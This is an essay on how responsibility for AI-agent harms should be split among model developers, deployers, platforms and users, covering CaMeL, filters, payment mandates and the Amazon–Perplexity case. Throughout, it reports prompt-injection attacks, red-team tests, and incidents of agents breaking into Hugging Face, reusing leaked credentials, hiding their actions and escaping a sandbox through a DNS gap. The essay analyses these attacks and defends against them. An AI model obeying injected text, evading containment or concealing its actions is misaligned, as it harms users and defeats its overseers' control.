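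Vellante and Case argue that agents need a more demanding arrangement than the cloud did, because authority passes along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. They want the parties to settle in advance what each may do, who can halt an agent, who keeps the evidence, and who covers the losses. The Forum's brief mentions the first three but not who covers the losses.

### What 272 experts thought

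*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whom specialists hold responsible. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them change their minds without deferring to whoever is most famous. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

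The experts considered 24 risks from AI, including security vulnerabilities, cyberattacks and risks from many agents interacting, and each rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and people affected by AI without necessarily using it. Saeri and colleagues counted ratings as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median and most equalled it.

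Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors scored about the same. Affected people mostly scored 2 or 3. But the experts rated users and affected people the most vulnerable to these risks, with medians of 4 or 5, and infrastructure providers the least. The parties the experts held most responsible therefore have less self-interest in reducing the risks than those most exposed to them.

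Some experts disagreed in their written comments. One argued that vulnerabilities lie in the whole system rather than the model, so the deployer should be primarily responsible. Another gave infrastructure providers a high score on multi-agent risks, because agents reach their tools over network connections on which providers could require authentication. A third, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife and thought users should bear more responsibility than its makers. Saeri and colleagues regard such disagreements as largely about values, so more data won't necessarily settle them.

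The study supports giving developers and public authorities a large share of the duty, but there are several reasons not to treat its ranking as final:

- The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they may worry more about AI than their colleagues do. About 79% came from Europe or North America.
- Each score combined three things: whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. A regulator with a strong duty and few resources could get the same score as a company with the opposite profile.
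- The list of actors had no category for shops, social networks and other online platforms. "Infrastructure provider" meant a supplier of computing power, cloud services or data for AI, which leaves out most of the firms that carry internet traffic.
- The last round ended in November 2025, before the break-ins of 2026 and before millions of people had personal agents.

Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. An expert who rated developers at 5 might still agree that a marketplace could stop hijacked purchases for less than half of what it would cost developers.

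## The case for model developers and the organisations that deploy agents

The argument for giving most of the preventive duty to the companies that develop and deploy agents has four premises:

1. Developers and deployers shape how an agent behaves.
2. They know more about its flaws than anyone else.
3. They profit from it.
4. They can fix a fault once for everyone.

If these premises are true, developers and deployers should act first, and shops, network firms and users should only deal with the remaining risks. The fourth premise matters most because it would make these companies the least-cost avoiders. This is why one developer's filter was better than separate checks at 100 shops in the earlier example.

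### How far the premises hold

The first premise is true, but developers and deployers control different things. Only a developer can change the model. For example, IT Brief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI found a model retaining instructions less reliably during long tasks, it changed the model's training to correct this.

A deployer controls the harness and usually the computers it runs on, which can matter more. In a second test, Eykholt and colleagues attacked a platform where customers build their own agents. They asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the server. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also bypass the model, because the platform let customers add tools whose code ran directly on its servers. Better training might have prevented the first attack but could not have prevented the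 second. Properly isolating the servers would have limited the damage from both.

The second premise is weakened by the fact that a company can have evidence of a flaw without noticing it. OpenAI missed chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another warning sign: a test run in which a model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed its automatic monitors' warnings about flawed training exercises.

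Developers also don't always share what they know. OpenAI had not publicly disclosed its agents' posts on the German wiki before outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. It then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). So the premise supports a duty to investigate and disclose at least as much as a duty to repair.

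These companies profit, or hope to. Profit pays for precautions that a volunteer could never afford, although it doesn't determine who can prevent a harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring of research models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the same profits are also a reason to release products quickly, and Anthropic wants an industry-wide way to slow development because it fears a race to the bottom.

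When a developer retrains a model to fix a fault, every product built on that model improves, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three families of models. But Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Retraining Claude to distrust web pages, for example, would do nothing about a rogue browser extension that forges a user's click. Deployers therefore depend on developers to fix the model, but have to fix their own harnesses.

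### What a developer can do

The most direct defence is to train a model to rank instructions by their source. The deployer's standing instructions come first, the user's requests next, and text from web pages or emails last. One method is to show the model pairs of responses to the same hostile page, one in which the agent obeys the page's instructions and one in which it ignores them and finishes the user's task. Training then makes the second response more likely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a model-level defence and notes that it offers no hard guarantee, because it depends on what the model has learned.

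A cautious model can also be less useful. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on 97 harmless tasks, it refused 52. The tasks came from a well-known test of prompt injection, and the researchers suspect the model associated the setting with attacks. If so, it may refuse much less in ordinary use.

Filters look for attacks without changing the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes filters that check what goes into a model, what comes out of it, or its internal activity. Other filters rewrite the input. DataFilter, for example, compares incoming text with the user's request and tries to remove hostile instructions while keeping the text needed for the task.

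Filters are hard to tune because attacks are rare. Suppose agents read 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 are hostile, and a filter catches 95% of the hostile pages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter will catch 95 hostile pages and raise 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. Making the filter less sensitive reduces the false alarms but lets more attacks through.

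Neither method does much against a criminal who is the agent's own principal. To limit this kind of misuse, a developer that runs its own model can check who its customers are, close the accounts of those who misuse it, and reserve riskier versions for people it has vetted. Anthropic's generally available models have filters that block prohibited hacking, while selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without them. Account checks work less well when customers buy access through a reseller, as the attacker in South Korea probably did.

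Developers also choose many of the default settings that deployers and users inherit. The Forum lists several safe defaults. An agent can browse without the user's logins unless a task requires them, ask for sensitive information one task at a time, and install tools only from a vetted directory. It can also refuse to open web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, which makes it harder for an attacker to steal private data by getting the agent to open an address that contains it.

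### What a deployer can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The dishwasher owner's agent would be able to read one receipt rather than ten years of email. A stricter version grants each permission when a step needs it and withdraws it immediately afterwards. The Forum points out that this is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, which are among the main reasons to have an agent.

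A spending limit doesn't change the chance of a hijacking, but it caps the loss. If the harness lets an agent spend no more than $200 a week, a hijacker can't take more than that, however persuasive the hidden text is. The limit has to be outside the model, where no text can change it.

Isolation restricts what an agent's computer can reach. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues attacked could run only commands on an approved list, which its developers had based on the commands it used most often in benchmark tests. They had left out the command for deleting files but included *sed*, which edits text, and *find*, which searches for files. Both have little-known features that can run any other command. The developers had also assumed that their cloud servers were secure enough because ordinary applications already ran there. But unlike an ordinary application, which does a fixed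 set of things, an agent can write and run new code because of something a stranger wrote.

Logs help a deployer trace a loss back to the page or email that caused it. The deployer should keep them where the agent can't alter them, since an agent may try to hide what it did, as one did in the British government's tests. A deployer can also require human confirmation before a risky step, but this works only if the person reads what they are confirming.

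### CaMeL, a design that restricts what hostile text can do

The precautions so far either try to recognise an attack or limit the damage afterwards. CaMeL, a design that researchers published in 2025, instead prevents text from outside the agent from changing the agent's plan. It develops an idea of Simon Willison's, which divides the work between two models. With CaMeL, the pump purchase would go roughly like this:

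1. A privileged model reads the woman's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program that finds the receipt, extracts the dishwasher's model number, looks for a matching pump under $80, and orders it to her home address.
2. Another piece of software, the interpreter, runs this program. It stores each result, such as the text of the receipt, without showing it to the privileged model.
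3. When a step involves understanding text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model can return a model number but can't send an email or place an order.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. For example, it might reject a delivery address that came from a web page.

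Suppose the repair forum contains a hidden instruction to forward the woman's inbox. The instruction may affect what the quarantined model returns, but the program has no step for forwarding mail, and nothing the model returns can add one.

The attacker can still corrupt the information that the program uses. A false forum post could lead to an order for the wrong pump, and a fake shop could offer the lowest price. If the program is written to try a second shop when the first has sold out, a hostile page can influence which shop gets the order. The fifth step would catch a changed address, but no policy can detect that a plausible part number is wrong.

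CaMeL also makes agents less capable. The privileged model has to plan before it sees any data, so its plan may have no suitable step when a tool returns something unexpected. It also can't follow instructions it finds during the task, even useful ones such as the steps in a repair guide. To get reasonable results, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to specify the format of every tool's output in advance.

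Researchers tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They measured the cost on 112 professional tasks from a benchmark called AssetOpsBench, and security on a separate benchmark with 949 attacked tasks per model. They also tested multi-CaMeL, an extended version of CaMeL.

| | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Change in tasks completed, average of five models | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
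| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | −13.4 points | about −14 points |
| Successful attacks, average of five models (12.9% without CaMeL) | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL was less valuable for the best models than the average suggests. Without it, most of the successful attacks were against two older models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A deployer using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would therefore have had fewer tasks completed and no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. They also ran CaMeL without any policies for the fifth step, so the results include neither the protection that step provides nor its drawbacks.

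The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL succeeded where one agent passed work to another. In a demonstration with three agents, all using CaMeL correctly, the researchers asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent read the database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The main agent put the resulting summary into its message to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step to send the email.

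Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. A deployer can manage this when it runs every agent. But if a customer's agent passes data to a shop's agent, the two companies running them have to agree on the channels, and neither can secure the exchange alone.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers can easily overestimate a defence if they test it only on known attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) concludes that defences based on prompts or training remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which such attackers had some success against every leading model. The memory-poisoning experiment showed the same pattern.

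CaMeL holds up better against reworded attacks because its protection of the plan doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording. But an attacker can still supply false information.

Combining defences helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a filter and a check in the harness each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. A filter and an agent built on the same model may well share weaknesses. OpenAI lists the need for independent controls among the lessons of the Hugging Face attack.

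A common objection to holding developers responsible is that nobody can fix prompt injection completely. Companies that sell protection agree. Mick McNeil, who runs Deliverance AI, which helps banks control their agents, said in an interview that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI's CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking*). His company assumes that an attack will get through and restricts what the agent can then reach.

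The objection rules out a duty to prevent every hijacking, but no one needs to impose that duty. Learned Hand's rule requires only precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent, and an imperfect filter can meet that standard. The objection does change the balance between developers and deployers, because a deployer that can rely less on the model has to rely more on permissions and limits.

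### What developers cannot see or control

Another objection is that a developer often doesn't know how others have set up its model. In the summer's tests, for example, Anthropic's models ran in an environment that Irregular had provided, and the British government's testers gave models from two developers access to the internet. In those tests, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Neither developer could have foreseen that.

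A developer can still make access conditional. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to confirm that the environment is sealed before each test, check that the task is solvable, and watch the agent in real time. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim may be false. These conditions would have addressed most of what went wrong in July. But they don't apply to ordinary customers, who are far more numerous, and Anthropic couldn't inspect all their systems anyway.

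Open-weight models are a harder problem. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't monitor the model, close an account or force anyone to install a better version. Many deployers have good reasons to use such models, and the GitHub assistant that IBM's team tested ran on several of them. Critics argue that strict duties on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore only push risky users elsewhere. These companies expect other models to catch up with theirs soon. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that many outside models, "including open-source ones", would soon be able to do what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

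How much this objection matters depends on the kind of harm. In hijacking and overreach, the deployer of an open-weight agent usually doesn't want the harm and can still use isolation, spending limits and logs. The deployer's duty should arguably be greater, since no developer is watching. In misuse, the deployer may be the criminal, so nothing on either list will restrain him unless the model refuses, and he can retrain it not to. The objection is therefore very strong for misuse, and it gives banks and other targets good reason not to rely on developers. It doesn't excuse developers of closed models from checking their own customers, because many criminals will use whatever model is most capable or convenient.

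### Why clicking "approve" is not enough

Deployers can shift some of the work to users by asking them to confirm each risky action. But users can't consent to instructions they can't see, such as the hidden text in the GitHub bug report.

Even visible requests wear people down, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve ten actions a day and one in 5,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 500 days, after thousands of harmless ones. The Forum worries that people who click through such requests create only an "illusion of oversight".

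Asking less often, as Muse does, helps, but what the request displays also matters. The words "new address, first order from this shop" would give the dishwasher owner more to notice than a total of $74. The harness can often detect these signs itself and could then block an unfamiliar address until the user enters it by hand. Approval is most useful for questions that only the user can answer, such as whether she meant to send the pump to her sister. It is a poor way to detect fraud, and a deployer shouldn't treat a click as proof that the user accepted a risk nobody had explained to her.

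### The model on trial

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, November 2026) makes a different criticism. It accepts that companies are responsible but argues that their safety practice wrongly focuses on the model alone. Developers use their safety frameworks to assess whether a model might evade control or pursue its own goals. When something goes wrong, people say that the model "went rogue" and overlook everyone who shaped it or set it to work.

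Singhal argues that a model's judgment comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and chose the thresholds for its safety tests. Singhal borrows a comparison from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction that keeps working after the engineer has gone home. A model similarly carries out other people's judgments, though training can change those judgments in ways none of these people expected. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible part has a conscience.

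The paper also distinguishes security from safety. Security means enforcing a boundary that its owner has set. Safety means that the whole system, including its users, poses no more risk than society will tolerate. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but laws, training and norms make a society safe from guns. On this view, a developer can fully satisfy its own framework while the agents that others build with its model remain dangerous.

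This describes the pump purchase well. A model can pass every test for deception and still order from a fake shop because the deployer gave it too much access or it had no way to verify the shop. Singhal also warns that every copy of a model shares its flaws, so although one fix helps everyone, as the fourth premise holds, a missed fault also affects everyone.

The criticism goes too far if it suggests that the model's tendencies are a distraction. No one had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and models in similar tests responded differently when they detected that a target was real. Developers have to study such differences to know what to retrain. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also reported failures in their own operations this summer, so they didn't blame the model alone. This reply doesn't undermine Singhal's proposal to trace responsibility along the whole chain and hold people and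 institutions to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Singhal thinks European rules are right to give separate duties to providers and deployers, but wants them to cover the people behind the model's training as well.

### What developers have accepted since the summer

Developers have taken on much more responsibility since July 2026, mostly by choice. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises and built a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action takes place.

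These measures did not prevent another escape. On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. It got onto the real internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

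OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The pause ended on October 1.

OpenAI described its new arrangements in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that frontier models now train without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The output also stops if that system goes down. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before its public release. OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. It has also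 brought in assessors from four outside organisations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI's willingness to stop valuable work is good evidence that it accepts a preventive duty. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to resume, which is the kind of arrangement Singhal criticises. Most of the changes concern research and testing, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that these settings differ from those in which customers use its products. For example, a 35-second halt for a research model does not help someone whose personal agent has just paid a fake shop.

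OpenAI has gone further in what it says the law should require. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. The company has also promised to work on shared industry standards "with or without government support".

### Where one company's duty ends

Developers and deployers broadly agree on the Forum's division of work, in which developers improve the model and deployers control what it can reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, deployers, users and the services that host models to secure "the systems they control". When one company fills both roles, as Meta does for Muse, there is little dispute over who is responsible.

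When the roles are separate, each company tends to treat its responsibility as ending with its own product. Anthropic makes outside testers responsible for isolation and live monitoring once it has reduced a model's safeguards for them. The platform in the second IBM test imposed few restrictions because its operators assumed that customers would add their own before putting an agent to real use. Deliverance lets the bank's administrator decide what an agent can access, and says the bank remains accountable if the agent fails. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the remaining risk with the user, who can do the least to reduce it.

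A better boundary would make whoever chooses a default responsible for making it safe, and whoever changes it responsible for the risks that the change plainly brings. Amazon would then have had to justify AgentCore's default of giving one agent access to all the others. A user who turns on "Act without asking" in Claude for Chrome would accept the risk that the agent makes mistakes while she isn't watching, but not the risk that another extension forges her clicks, because the setting came with no warning about that.

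## The case for the online platforms on which agents act

A criminal who runs an open-weight model in his own harness can ignore every safeguard that developers and deployers have added since the summer. The shops, banks and code repositories that his agent visits still have to deal with it. That is the starting point of the argument that platform operators should carry most of the preventive duty:

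1. The harm happens on the platform.
2. The platform sees the action and its context, such as a customer's past orders.
3. It can refuse the action or reverse it.
4. It has to defend itself against hostile agents whatever developers do.

Platforms already have to defend themselves, and this matters most because it makes further precautions cheap. A bank that already checks for stolen logins can extend those checks to hijacked agents at little extra cost, while a developer would have to build a new filter.

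PyPI is the best evidence for this view. Its security system automatically removed the harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, and nobody had to work out that the uploader was an AI or who was running it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its agents broke into their systems are evidence against this view, because neither had noticed the break-in. A platform may be well placed to detect an attack and still miss it. PyPI routinely accepts software from strangers and has designed its defences for that risk, but many companies with a website haven't built defences of that kind.

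An attack can also involve several platforms. If hidden text on the repair forum makes the dishwasher owner's agent send her pump to a thief, the forum could have removed the text but loses nothing by leaving it up. The shop, which may lose $74, never sees the forum. The shop can cancel an order until the van leaves, but some harms can't be reversed by anyone. For example, a mailbox provider can't recall a stolen email.

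### What a platform can do

Websites used to recognise automated visitors by signs such as impossibly fast clicking or an address with a bad reputation. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), these signs are becoming less useful because agents can work inside a user's own browser and avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that revealed older bots. Platforms therefore also need controls that limit the damage when they can't tell who is acting.

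A rate limit caps the number of requests that one account or internet address can make in a given time. If the overloaded parts shop allowed each account one page a minute, the load from ten thousand agents would fall from 500 requests a second to about 167. The agents would finish their 30 pages in half an hour, which few of their owners would mind. But a rate limit can't stop a single bad order, and an attacker can get around it by using many accounts.

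A platform can also give agents their own accounts, so that they no longer sign in as their users. If the woman's agent had a separate login tied to her account, the shop could record what the agent did and block it without locking her out. Pattison and colleagues suggest building on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which people already use to let one app read their calendar in another. The shop would issue the agent a token, a string of characters that carries certain permissions, so the agent would never need her password.

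The permissions can be narrow. A token for buying the pump might allow one order under $80, shipped to an address already on file, and expire that evening. A hijacked agent could still buy the wrong pump but couldn't send it to a stranger. A deployer can set similar limits in its harness, but the shop's limits hold even when the harness has a bug.

For actions that are hard to undo, the shop can impose a delay or ask the customer to confirm. The confirmation request has to reach her through a channel the agent doesn't control. A code sent by email is useless, because her agent reads her email.

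Too many requests would bring back approval fatigue, so the shop has to choose when to ask. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000,000 purchases are hijacked, at a cost of $150 each. Suppose that 5% of orders go to a new address, including all the hijacked ones, and that customers catch every theft they are asked about. If the shop asks only about these orders, it sends 250 requests for each theft it stops. By Learned Hand's rule, this is worthwhile if each request costs less than 60 cents, including the customer's time and any lost sales. If the shop asked about every order, each request would have to cost less than 3 cents.

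### One purchase with a signed record

Payment companies are building controls for agents. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It works with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) and relies on digital signatures. To sign a document, a phone uses a secret key to compute a code from the document's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that secret key and that nobody has changed the document since.

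The protocol calls its signed documents mandates. The pump purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The woman tells her agent what she wants. If she wants it to buy the pump while she is asleep, she signs an intent mandate that specifies the product, the price limit and an expiry date. If she plans to approve the order herself, her approval comes later.
2. The agent chooses a pump. The shop draws up a cart with the item, the $74 price and the delivery address, and signs it.
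3. Her phone shows her the cart. She approves it, and the phone signs it with a key that the agent can't use. This makes it a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate goes to the payment network and her bank. It ties the payment to the approved cart and flags that an agent was involved.
5. The payment firms check the signatures and accept or decline the payment.
6. The shop sends the pump, and the parties keep the mandates in case of a dispute.

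If a hijacker changed the address after the third step, the signatures would no longer match. The record therefore proves that this shop offered these terms and that someone with the woman's phone approved them. A shop that receives an order through an ordinary web form has no such proof.

The record doesn't prove that she read the address, that the shop is honest or that the pump fits her dishwasher. Every signature can still be valid if hidden text steers the agent to a fake shop before the second step. An intent mandate proves even less about a purchase made while she sleeps, because she never saw the cart and a fake pump at $79 is within her limit.

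Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses a different problem by having agents sign their web requests, so that a shop can recognise an approved agent before checkout. But a hijacked agent can sign its requests too, so the signature identifies the agent but not whose instructions it is following. Signed records should make it easier to decide who bears a loss, though they don't settle the question alone. The protocol also covers only shopping and payment, so it wouldn't stop an agent from forwarding someone's inbox.

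### Whether the user's permission is enough

These controls are for platforms that allow agents. Amazon wants to bar some companies' agents, and its lawsuit against Perplexity raises the question of whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to use a service whose owner objects.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string (a label that a browser sends with each request), which would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Bristows' *Agentic AI* reports that Amazon contended that Perplexity's servers direct the agent, so Perplexity itself enters the customer's account. Perplexity replied that none of its computers ever contacted Amazon's, and that the agent is only software, with no intent beyond its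 user's instructions.

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a temporary injunction in March. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform to enter an account. About a week later, two appeals judges suspended the injunction while the appeal went ahead (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

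At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. One possibility he suggested, as Stockopedia reported, was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. The court rejected that analogy in August. It held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because the user's browser sent every request and Perplexity's servers only supplied directions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal statute could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

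This reasoning let the judges avoid deciding whose permission counts, because Perplexity didn't need anyone's permission if it never entered Amazon's computers. Bristows sees a difficulty in holding that the agent depended on Perplexity's instructions but that its actions belonged entirely to the user. The judges stressed how little they were deciding, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

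Security played only a small part. The court called Amazon's argument about cyber risk "weak" because Amazon had offered little evidence that the agent would introduce any. Bristows wonders whether the Hugging Face attack, which happened after the hearing, would have changed the analysis. The attack probably shouldn't have changed it much, since those agents were hacking in a test with reduced safeguards, while Comet's agent was shopping in a customer's account. The PleaseFix demonstrations that same month, in which one email was enough to hijack an AI browser, would have been better evidence for Amazon.

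The ruling also depends on Comet's design. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might treat an agent differently if it contacts a platform's servers directly. Muse runs in the cloud, so Meta can't assume that the decision protects it. This distinction is odd from a security point of view, because the court's reasoning favours agents that work inside the user's own browser, where a hijacker can reach all the user's logged-in accounts and a shop has the most trouble telling the agent from the customer.

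### Amazon turns to contract law

According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), Amazon petitioned the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents that could be destructive. The court refused on September 10.

But in a footnote to the August opinion, the court explained that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Enforcing such terms can be effective. LinkedIn failed to use the same hacking statute to stop a company called hiQ from collecting its public data, but later won because hiQ had broken its user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

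*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This could matter because the ruling rested on what those servers did. The case is back before the trial court, and the amended complaint is the latest reported step.

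One difficulty for Amazon is that its rules on agents may bind only its own customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that they apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and not to third parties like Perplexity. If so, the customers are the ones breaking the contract. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries in comments published with McCarthy's article that such terms could expose people to serious legal trouble unless they checked for permission at every site they visited. He also accepts that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors, though he expects them to claim more of it than they should.

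Amazon can also block agents without a court's help. It began blocking Muse the day before it filed the new complaint, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had accepted. So a user's permission protects Perplexity from one kind of hacking claim, at least at this early stage of the case, but it doesn't give Perplexity's or Meta's agent a right to access Amazon's site.

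### Security as a reason to shut out rivals

Pattison and colleagues think the law should give a user's agent something closer to a right of entry. They argue that if a woman is entitled to use a shop, an agent she has authorised is exercising her entitlement and doesn't need one of its own. A platform might reasonably stop her from lending her account to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid for one. An agent would never have been a customer, so letting it in doesn't lose the platform a sale of that kind. The agent is more like her choice of browser, which shouldn't matter to the shop.

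Under the proposal, an agent would be let in only if its user has authorised it, it identifies itself as authorised, and it stays within the task she gave it. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them only in response to a concrete risk, such as fraud, server load or a threat to other people's privacy. Each restriction would have to serve its stated purpose, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm. Safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to happen would count as evidence, so platforms could act before anyone is harmed.

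The paper mainly warns that platforms will present commercial restrictions as security measures. A shop that blocks every outside agent in the name of safety while promoting its own protects its business, whether or not it makes anyone safer. One author works at Imbue, an AI company, so this side of the dispute has commercial interests too.

Amazon has an obvious commercial motive for objecting to other companies' agents, because it offers its own assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me, which lets customers shop across brands inside Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). But it can still have a real security problem. Constantin reports that Amazon has complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' passwords, which are fair security concerns. Amazon also objects that agents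 bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is a commercial concern.

Muse's secure storage only partly addresses the complaint about passwords. It hides them from the model, but Meta still stores the password to someone's Amazon account, and a thief who broke into the storage might get it.

A total ban would probably fail the paper's test, because Amazon could deal with both security concerns by requiring agents to identify themselves and giving them limited-access tokens instead of passwords. Amazon doesn't think it should have to. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and argued that they should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Platforms also argue that they own their computers and have no general duty to help competitors. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in 2004, in a case about Verizon's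 telephone network. Pattison and colleagues accept that this precedent is against them, so they want new legislation. They add that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a site without the owner's approval.

The comparison with a browser is good but incomplete, because a browser doesn't usually decide what to buy, and a stranger's forum post can't normally make it send the goods elsewhere. The claim that an agent gains nothing from access also overlooks the company behind it, which may earn subscriptions or commissions from the purchases. Under a better rule, the user's permission would be enough for risks that fall on her, such as a poor choice of pump, and the platform could set conditions for risks that fall on other people, such as refunds for hijacked orders and overloaded servers.

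Blanket bans may also make platforms less safe. Perplexity had little reason to label its agent when Amazon would have used the label to block it. As long as legitimate agents lose access by identifying themselves, their developers will disguise them as people, and shops will find it harder to detect fraudsters who disguise their agents the same way. Amazon seems to be extending its bans, since TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that it plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

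### Small sites and volunteers

Amazon can afford engineers to detect agents and lawyers to sue the agents' makers, but a parts shop with three employees can't. The separate checks at 100 shops had the same problem, costing far more than the fraud they prevented. A small shop can avoid it by renting its checkout from a company like Shopify or Stripe, which spreads the cost of a check over many merchants.

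Volunteers have a harder problem because they lack time. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, started editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteer reviewers soon flagged the agent, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the reviewers. If just one agent submits an article every ten minutes and a volunteer needs 20 minutes to check each, two volunteers must work without a break to keep up.

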